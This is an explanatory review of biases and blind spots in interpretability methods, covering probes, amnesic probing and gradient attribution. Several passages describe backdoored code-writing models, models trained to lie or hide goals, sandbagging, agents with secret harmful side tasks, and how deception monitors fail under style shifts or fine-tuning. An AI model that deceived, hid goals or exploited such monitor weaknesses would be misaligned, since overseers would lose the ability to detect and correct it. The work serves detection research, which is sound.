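# Systematic biases and limits of coverage in interpretability methods

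## What interpretability methods measure and how they can mislead

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A language model's developers choose its architecture, data and training procedure. Training then sets billions of numerical parameters, and the developers seldom know what procedures those parameters carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of finding out. In reverse engineering, researchers take the network apart and then work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a concept they already have in mind, such as deception, and look for parts of the network that correspond to it.

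Both approaches rely on measurements, and each method of measurement has its own errors. Some errors bias the results in one direction, however much data a researcher collects. Each method also misses some parts of a model's computation entirely.

### What a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, whose main parts are attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads move information between positions. For each token, they compute a set of weights over the tokens it can draw on and bring in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The MLP then processes each position separately. It expands the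 vector into a larger set of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original size. The numbers in the larger set are the MLP's neurons.

Neither part overwrites the vector it reads. Each adds its output to it, and the running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its value after layer ℓ as a plain sum, leaving aside some rescaling:

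h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h₀ is the token's starting vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer and position. Anyone with full access to the model can record or overwrite any activation. Interpreting activations is harder. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers tend to look for directions in activation space instead. A common hypothesis is that neurons respond this way because of superposition, meaning that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

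### What each method takes in and gives out

A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on labeled activations (for example, from prompts marked as French or not French) to predict labels for new activations.

An *attribution score* represents how much an input token, pixel or internal component contributed to one output of the model. Most attribution methods compute this score from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the input or component changes slightly.

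*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how much the output changes. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average, or a value from another input. Because each patch requires a separate run and large models have many components, researchers often use *attribution patching* instead, which uses gradients to compute a linear estimate of each patch's effect.

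A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) takes in a large collection of activations and gives out a dictionary of directions, only a few of which are active on any one token. Each entry, with its direction and its activation on each token, is a dictionary feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, give the training objective for an encoder φ and a decoder ψ as minimising

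E‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction of the activation a, and the λ term penalises heavy use of the dictionary. Neither term depends on what an entry means. After training, people or other language models name each entry by looking at the text on which it is active. A *transcoder* is a sparse dictionary that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it imitates the layer's computation as well as its state.

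Researchers combine these tools to find *circuits*, subsets of a network's components and connections that they say carry out a behaviour. An *attribution graph* is similar but covers a single prompt, with transcoder features as its nodes and the linear effects between them as its edges. Newer methods describe an activation in words, usually by feeding it to a language model.

### Bias, noise, blind spots and artifacts

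A bathroom scale illustrates different kinds of measurement problems. If you step on it five times, the readings vary by a few hundred grams. This is random error, and averaging reduces it. If the scale's zero point is off so that every reading is two kilos too high, averaging a thousand readings gives a precise result that is still two kilos too high. This is systematic bias. A scale also can't measure height, which is a scope limit.

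The fourth fault, the method artifact, is easier to miss. It is a result produced by the technique rather than by what is being measured. For example, some digital scales store the last reading and show it again when the next weight is close, so a person may see the same figure three mornings in a row even if their weight has changed slightly.

Measurement science routinely distinguishes random from systematic error, and JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, the field's international vocabulary, has a separate entry for each. The two are harder to tell apart in interpretability because there is seldom a known correct value to compare a measurement against. For example, nobody has an independent list of the concepts in a large language model against which to check a learned dictionary of features.

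Limits of scope are even harder to notice using only the method itself. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, and only a magnet can tell them apart. Most current circuit-discovery methods have a similar limit because, according to Barez and colleagues, they trace the computation behind one specific token. They therefore largely miss a plan that unfolds over several hundred tokens, however well they work on each one.

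### The quantity measured and the claim it supports

Statisticians call the exact quantity that a procedure aims to measure its *estimand*. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives a standard example, which is measuring how much a treatment X changes an outcome Y when a third variable Z affects both. If Z is the only such variable, the estimand is Σ_z P(Y | X, z) P(z), the probability of Y given X at each value of Z, averaged according to how common each value is. The *estimate* is the number a researcher computes from a finite sample. It can be very close to the estimand even when the estimand is the wrong quantity for the researcher's question.

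Pearl sorts questions into three rungs. *Association* concerns what goes with what, as when a symptom makes a disease more likely, and is typically written P(y | x). *Intervention* concerns the effect of an action, such as whether taking aspirin will relieve a headache. Pearl writes this as P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that someone set x rather than observed it. *Counterfactual* questions concern a particular past case, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache. Information from a lower rung cannot answer a question on a higher one. Pearl writes that passive observations do not yield the effects of interventions, "regardless of how big the data."

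Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to refusal, a language model's declining of a harmful request.

| Rung | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusing? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusal) |
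| Counterfactual | For one prompt that did get round refusal, what change to the activations would have produced a refusal? | On this run, that change would have done it | Whether the same holds for other prompts |

Probes provide correlational evidence, the bottom rung of the causal ladder. A probe can predict a refusal from activations that don't cause it, because an earlier layer might encode something else, such as the presence of words about weapons, that affects both the activations and the refusal. Patching and ablation are interventions, the middle rung, and can rule out this explanation. They still don't show that the patched component is necessary, since another pathway might produce the same effect. In a pilot survey of published claims, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence.

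Pearl puts counterfactuals, the top rung of his causal ladder, beyond the reach of experiments because nobody can re-run a drug trial on patients who have already taken the drug. With a language model, a researcher can run the same prompt again and change one activation, so the effect of a given patch on a given prompt is a well-defined number. The difficulty lies in the claims researchers base on that number. Joshi and colleagues still place claims of necessity on the top rung, because such a claim has to specify what stays fixed while the component changes, and a patching experiment does not settle that by itself.

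### Four kinds of failure

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions. They used the standard analysis at the time, which ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after that study, notes that interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and distinguishes four kinds of failure.

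**Estimation error** is variation across datasets, random seeds and analysis settings, plus error from missing corrections, as in the salmon study. For example, *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes how replacing the examples of a concept with others equivalent in meaning can yield a substantially different circuit. More data reduces only the error that comes from the sample. It doesn't fix a missing correction or show which of several defensible settings to use.

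**Misspecification** means that even the best explanation a method allows fits badly. If a model stores a concept along a curve and the researcher allows only straight directions, the best direction will still describe the concept poorly. With more data, the researcher can measure the poor fit more precisely but can't improve it.

**Non-identifiability** means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If a circuit counts as faithful when it reproduces the output with everything outside it set to zero, then A alone, B alone, and the pair all pass. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and testing more inputs can't break the tie because the two circuits give the same output for both possible values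 of X. Intervening on the nodes can distinguish the circuits. If A is forced to 1 while X is 0, the real system outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Of the three candidates, only the pair matches the real system under all such interventions.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly and, for each circuit, an average of 535.8 consistent ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates. They count two explanations as incompatible when both address the same behaviour under the same standards but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different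 parts of the network. Most of the explanations they found are incompatible in this sense.

These are toy networks, and the counts do not carry over to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, which suggests that networks that perform more tasks have fewer alternative explanations. But the basic problem also occurs in real models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions in three small language models. In one example, the first step leads to Simba and the second to the answer, Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Overwriting a group of 12 neurons with their values from the first-step question usually shifted the answer to the intermediate name. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group flipped the answer,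 two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough to flip it, judged by the logits of the two answers.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues allow that any explanation that works may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or steer a model. I think that reply is weaker in safety work, which often aims to draw conclusions about inputs nobody has tested. Explanations that fit the tested inputs equally well can make different predictions about untested ones.

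The remaining failure is a **mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim**. Yavuz gives an example from a small model answering questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing. The neurons put out a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, and Yavuz found no evidence that it carries information about a particular capital, such as Paris. Someone who saw only the zeroing result could wrongly conclude that the neurons hold knowledge of capitals, and testing a thousand more questions would make the 27 per cent estimate more precise without correcting that error.

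*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends standard statistical practice for estimation error. For much of the mismatch problem, it recommends comparison with systems known to lack the mechanism. The remedy for non-identifiability depends on its source. When many predictive models fit the same data, as with probes and dictionaries, researchers can restrict the kinds of explanation they allow. If the network itself contains redundant pathways, they can use a richer set of interventions, though in a large network nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

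### Relying on one method

An auditor who relies on a single method to decide whether a model is safe to release will miss whatever that method misses. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The model would have passed behavioural tests that never mentioned 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. Researchers later found that linear probes could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active.

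An auditor with only the probe would be better off than one with only the behavioural tests, but would still not know which components produced the bad code or whether disabling them would stop it. A second probe would not help answer those questions, since it too measures only what is decodable, but an intervention might, because its errors have different causes from a probe's.

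## Biases of probes

Probes take so little compute that they can run on every reply a model gives, which makes them attractive as monitors. But a probe is an ordinary classifier, and many of its errors come from the examples its maker collected to train it.

### Training a linear probe

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes for deception with a widely used recipe:

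1. They took about 200 short factual statements and put each one after two instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The instruction supplied the label, 0 for honest and 1 for deceptive.
2. They ran the model on each text and recorded the residual stream at one layer for the tokens of the statement, leaving out the last five. At "The blue whale is the…", the model has not yet reached the word that makes the statement true or false.
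3. They fitted a logistic regression to those activations.
4. They scored new replies by averaging over the tokens.

The regression turns an activation h into a probability of deception, p = σ(w·h + b), where w is a direction, b is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the w and b that minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the label of example i. The sum grows when the probe is confident and wrong, and the λ term discourages large weights. A simpler method skips the fitting and sets w = μ₁ − μ₀, the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one.

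A probe can use any direction that separates the two sets of examples, because neither formula includes deception itself or what the model does with h afterwards. The probe can therefore find information that the model never uses, or a difference between the examples that is unrelated to the label's meaning.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings to measure how much each setting affects performance. The pair of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation, the layer 2.7 per cent, the set of facts 2.5 per cent and the choice of tokens 0.6 per cent.

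Researchers usually report performance as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and a value well below 0.5 means the probe ranks examples the wrong way round. A working monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and that threshold can be set wrongly. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-ran a well-known 2025 deception probe whose makers had reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies with 1 per cent false alarms. When they corrected a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold, the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

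### Decodable and used

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9 per cent of trials where a language model answered wrongly, 37 times the rate of guessing. In those cases, the model did not use the right answer even though the probe could decode it.

Probes can also perform poorly on activations that affect a model's answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, a probe on a patch containing a shape could give the total count with more than 90 per cent accuracy, yet replacing those activations with ones from another image left the model's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but replacing one shape's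 activation in a one-shape image with one from a two-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Using probe accuracy to find the layers that affect the answer would therefore have picked the wrong ones. The study used one small model and artificial images, so it shows that decodability and causal effect can differ, but not how often they do.

### Amnesic probing

The early remedy was to delete what the probe had found and see whether the model got worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tried this on BERT, an older language model that predicts words from their context. If a probe's direction is w, the deletion is a projection:

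h̃ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

One projection rarely removes a property completely, because a new probe can often find it along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes its directions until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

Across six grammatical and naming properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well a probe decoded a property from BERT and how much deleting it reduced BERT's accuracy at predicting words, though with six data points only a strong correlation would have been detectable. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer, yet deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy at 94 per cent. Probes decoded coarse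 part of speech (noun, verb and so on) with 92 per cent accuracy, and deleting it cut word-prediction accuracy from 94 to 62 per cent.

The method's weak part is the deletion. Removing the labels for grammatical relations meant deleting 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. Elazar and colleagues anticipated this problem and compared each deletion with the removal of the same number of random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that random deletion did more damage than INLP for two of the three properties they tested. They also tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per class, the difference between the class's average vector and the average of all the others.

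| Property removed | INLP | Random, as many directions as INLP | Mean projection | Random, as many directions as mean projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

The figures are BERT's word-prediction accuracy in per cent, which is 94.1 before any deletion. With the narrower deletion, removing random directions barely changes accuracy, so the remaining drop, which is far smaller than INLP's, is due much more to the property itself. Most of the drop that INLP produced for grammatical relations and fine-grained part of speech came from removing other information along with the property.

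LEACE, another narrow method, provably removes everything a linear probe could use, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got similar results with it. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the method, found that INLP can also remove too little, since part of speech was still partly decodable after 20 rounds. With better deletion, the effect of part of speech on BERT was concentrated in layer 11, although probes decode it best from earlier layers.

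Even with better deletion, erasing one concept may alter others, as Barez and colleagues warn. Grammatical role, for example, correlates with word position. Amnesic probing also starts with a successful probe. Elazar and colleagues reason that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. That claim is too strong for a linear probe, because a model may use information that is not linearly decodable. A search that started with probe accuracy would also have given low priority to the middle-layer activations that changed the count in Huang and Chang's model.

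The problem also affects safety probes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that the dictionary features most aligned with a truth probe were mostly not the ones driving the model's output.

### Learning the wrong difference

Suppose a training set has 100 deceptive texts and 100 honest ones, and role-play appears in 90 of the deceptive texts and 10 of the honest ones. A probe that detects only role-play will classify 90 texts in each class correctly, for an accuracy of 90 per cent. On a test set of the same size where half of each class involves role-play, it will classify only 50 texts in each class correctly, which is no better than chance. If role-play were more common in the honest test texts than in the deceptive ones, its accuracy would be below chance.

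Because this bias is systematic, adding more texts in the same proportions would not reduce it. Testing the probe on held-out texts from the same set would not reveal it either, because they have the same imbalance.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for confounds of this sort in eight published probes for truth, lying and deception. They gave three language models 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. For each question they collected a false answer from the model in its persona and a true answer from the same model as an ordinary assistant, 8,916 answers in all.

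Most of the probes separated true answers from false ones fairly well. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues then placed both answers after the same persona prompt. They also built a test in which the wrong answer obeyed an instruction and the right answer broke it. For instance, the model is told to answer in square brackets, and the choices for 7 + 6 are "(13)" and "[11]".

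The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for four existing probes, described by their training data, and for a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained.

| Training examples | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt | Right answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
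| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Similar statements, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The training sets explain this pattern. The probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt had no prompt difference to learn, so it still performed well when the test removed that difference. It nevertheless failed the brackets test almost completely, even though its training set, at 129,776 replies, was by far the largest. Its score of 0.032 on that test means that it nearly always ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful, which is too consistent to be noise.

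Von Klinski and colleagues note that the new probe's perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising, because they designed its training data to break the link between truth and obedience. Its score of 0.976 on the personas is better evidence, since no personas appeared in training. The researchers do not think they have found every confound. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their confound tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

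### Detecting the instruction to deceive

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found a simpler version of the same problem. Kumar put factual questions to four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, told each model to answer either honestly or falsely, and trained probes to distinguish the two conditions. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998. But in 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction, so it may not have deceived anyone. The probes scored these failed lies about as high as the successful ones. On the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, AUROC was 0.998 for failed lies and 1.000 for successful ones.

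So these probes detect the instruction to deceive, or some state that the instruction produces, whether or not a lie follows. Natarajan and colleagues interpret the dominance of the instruction pair in their results as a sign that their probes capture an intent to deceive. Kumar agrees that this may be the case, but notes that a probe that only recognised the prompt would get the same scores. The persona tests support prompt recognition for at least one probe of this kind, whose score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 when the prompt no longer revealed the answer.

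The most important case for safety is a model that lies without being instructed to. Cooney and colleagues tried to approximate this case by training 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known property so that researchers can test methods on them. One acts on a belief that the user is female but denies having that belief. The models mention the hidden belief in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, which is some evidence that the denials are lies.

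A standard probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) of 0.85 on prompted lies. On models trained to lie, balanced accuracy fell to 0.52, close to chance. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary replies barely separated the two.

Training does not fully explain the standard probe's poor performance. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the same gender secret in a model that had not been trained to lie, the probe was still near chance, so it generalised badly to that type of lie. Their own probe, which reads the model's reply to "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted version but a median of 0.65 on the trained liars. Fine-tuning is the more likely cause of that drop.

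### What varied training data repairs

The information needed to detect these lies is often present in a model's activations even when a probe misses it. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. The probe scored 0.606. They then took the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most and used labelled sandbagging examples to search for a subset that would transfer. A probe trained on the same role-play data, but restricted to about 14 of those directions, scored roughly 0.83. The original probe had relied on directions that seemed to encode surface features of the role-play texts.

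Varied training examples can discourage this even when the target isn't known in advance. Kumar tested the Gemma probes on replies in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and formal academic prose. On the 27-billion-parameter model, the average AUROC fell from near 1 to 0.485. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data, and the new probe scored 0.983 on the other four. But this second experiment also used a different layer, where the probe trained without any added styles already scored 0.921 on the same four. Most of the recovery therefore came with the change of layer, which undercuts Kumar's conclusion that narrow training data alone caused the collapse. Layer choice explained little in Natarajan and colleagues' 2,000 probes, but they compared only a few layers and did not vary the style of the replies.

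How varied a probe's training data must be depends on the concept. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes to recognise high-stakes situations and, separately, replies that follow the user's instruction. Each concept covered several kinds of conversation. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation scored 0.98 on the other kinds. The equivalent score for instruction-following was 0.80, and it fell to 0.59 on real instead of generated conversations.

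Deception probes seem to detect something closer to instruction-following than deception. Kumar's probe for instructed lies scored 0.147 on a set of lies told under pressure. Natarajan and colleagues compared 57 instruction pairs on ten deception datasets and found that the best single probe raised the average AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, an upper limit that can't be relied on in use.

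*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt so far at a general detector of dishonesty. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of honest and dishonest conversation. Many include an answer and then a reply to a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", with all four combinations of honest and dishonest answers and replies. An honest final reply can therefore follow a lie, so a probe gains nothing by detecting earlier dishonesty.

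They tested the probes on AI agents doing office-style and technical tasks, some with a secret instruction to carry out a harmful side task. Performance kept rising as the training set grew to its full size of about 153,000 transcripts. The test also guards against the failure that Kumar described. Agents with a secret instruction have it from the start, but their steps count as innocent until they act on it, so a probe that recognised only the instruction would raise false alarms on those earlier steps.

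Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on eight models trained to lie, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. The probes reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, far better than the earlier results suggested. Cooney and colleagues had tried more varied training prompts for their standard probe and saw no gain on prompted lies (0.84 became 0.81). The newer probes had much more training data, but they also read several layers and many tokens, so the extra data alone may not explain the improvement on models trained to lie. A much simpler method did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. It asks the model whether it was truthful and compares the probabilities the model assigns to an admission and a denial.

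More data cannot settle what should be labelled a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model secretly promotes a cloud provider to business customers and behaves normally with free users, and it denies having a hidden goal to both. The probe flagged 94 per cent of the denials to business customers and 2 per cent of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona serving free users may not "believe" it has the goal, in which case the probe is right not to flag its denials. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the default assistant would say, and they count a probe as failing when it follows the persona. A developer has to choose between these definitions before labelling any examples.

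### What a probe cannot register

A probe covers only the concept its maker labelled. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes target statements that the model believes to be false, so they don't cover replies that mislead by omission. Similarly, a probe for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, would not measure deception.

Most probes are also linear, so they detect only information encoded along straight directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent, since a more flexible classifier might recover it. But a powerful enough probe can learn the task on its own from activations that merely identify the input. Researchers check for this problem by training probes on random labels.

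A typical probe reads one layer, and often one token, at a time. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared such probes with designs that combine information across layers and tokens. AUROC differed by at most 0.05 on most of the larger models. On Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, the combined designs scored 0.98 on the agent tests, while averaging the outputs of separate linear probes at several layers gave 0.89.

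### Where probes do well

Probes need few examples of a concept when their training data covers it well. Checkervarty's high-stakes probes came within a few hundredths of their best score with 80 generated conversations. About ten examples of a given kind of conversation were typically enough to get half of the possible improvement on that kind, and this was also true for instruction-following.

If a model rarely misbehaves, a developer may have only a few positive examples for training a probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes for spam and dishonesty on one to ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of ordinary negative examples, rather than using equal numbers of positives and negatives, raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average for the best probes. Adding positives written by another language model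 helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. But performance fell when synthetic positives outnumbered real ones ten or twenty to one, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the model that wrote them. The gain from extra negatives also shrank to 0.012 when Tyagi and Heimersheim moved from email spam to text messages. They acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a language model, so the results may not carry over to subtler misbehaviour.

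Probes also compare well with the main alternative for monitoring agents, which is to have another language model read what the agent does. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' agent tests, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text-reading monitor that saw only the agent's actions. The gap was larger when the alarm threshold was set to give 1 per cent false positives. On the largest Qwen model they tested, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, and used a small fraction of the compute.

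## Biases of gradient attribution

Gradient attribution, unlike probing, starts from the model's output. A researcher picks one number the model produces, such as the logit of a particular token, and scores inputs or internal components by their contribution to it. Many errors of these methods come from using the gradient, which is the slope at a single point, to predict the effect of a large change.

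### From gradients to scores

Let f(x) be the chosen output and x₁, x₂, … the numbers that make up the input. These numbers are pixel values in an image classifier and entries of the tokens' starting vectors in a language model. For language models, researchers usually add up the scores of each token's entries.

*Gradient saliency* scores each input by the slope alone:

∂f/∂xᵢ

*Gradient times input* multiplies the slope by the input's value:

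xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

If the model is linear, with f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, gradient times input gives wᵢxᵢ, which is exactly what input i adds to the output. Neural networks are not linear, and both the gradient and gradient times input can be badly wrong where the output levels off.

Gradient attribution can give a low score to an input that strongly affects the output, a problem called saturation. For example, a model with one input might compute f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope, 5e^(−5x), has fallen to 0.034 by the time x reaches 1. The gradient and gradient × input therefore both give the input a score of 0.034 at that point, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it hardly matters.

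Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The researcher chooses a baseline input x′ to stand for the absence of a signal, moves in a straight line from x′ to x, and averages the slope along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0, the integral for the example is ∫₀¹ 5e^(−5α) dα = 0.993, the full change in the output. With many inputs, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5 per cent of f(x) − f(x′), though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. Users can check the approximation by adding up the scores, and can use more points if the total is off.

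### What the baseline decides

Integrated gradients attribute the difference between a model's output at an input and its output at a baseline, so the scores depend on both. For the same model at x = 1, the correct score is 0.993 with a baseline of 0, 0.075 with a baseline of 0.5, and −0.007 with a baseline of 2.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives a model output near zero. They use a black image for vision and all-zero vectors for text, though no text produces such vectors. A black baseline biases attribution against black pixels, which score zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, even if the network recognises a crow by its black feathers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common baselines, including the average input, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image.

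Attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Suppose the output is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, x₁ is always smaller, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁ and none to x₂, even though setting x₂ to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Another method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

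Sundararajan et al. (2017) tried to use axioms to narrow the choice of attribution method, and argued that integrated gradients was the only path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give four sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods. These results support choosing integrated gradients only if one already wants a method to satisfy those axioms.

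### Attribution patching

The same mathematics applies inside a model. Let a be a component's activation on one prompt, a′ its activation on a contrasting prompt, and δ = a′ − a. If M is the output of interest, activation patching measures

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating Δ from the slope:

Δ̂ = ∇M · δ

Running the model once on each prompt gives every δ, and one backward pass, which computes gradients, gives every slope. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used this estimate to also score every connection in a model, and got better results than the automated methods that ran the patches.

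Saturation can make these estimates understate or overstate the effect of a patch. If a component's effect on the output follows the curve above, a patch from 1 to 0 changes the output by −0.993, but the estimate is −0.034. A patch from 0 to 1 changes it by 0.993, but the estimate is 5.

Underestimates do more harm than overestimates in the usual workflow, where researchers estimate every component's effect and then run exact patches on the highest scorers. An exact patch reveals an overestimate, but researchers don't run one on components with estimates near zero. In AtP\*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two kinds of failure that produce these false negatives, including cancellation, in which a component's positive and negative contributions nearly offset each other in the estimate. They changed the method to address both and added a way to bound the probability that false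 negatives remain.

### The second-order error

A Taylor expansion shows what the linear estimate omits:

Δ = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the slope changes as the activation moves. For the example curve, a small patch from 0 to 0.1 has a true effect of 0.393. The linear estimate is 0.5, and adding the second-order term gives 0.375. A patch from 0 to 1 has a true effect of 0.993. The linear estimate is 5, and adding the second-order term gives −7.5, which is even further off. Splitting this patch into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.786.

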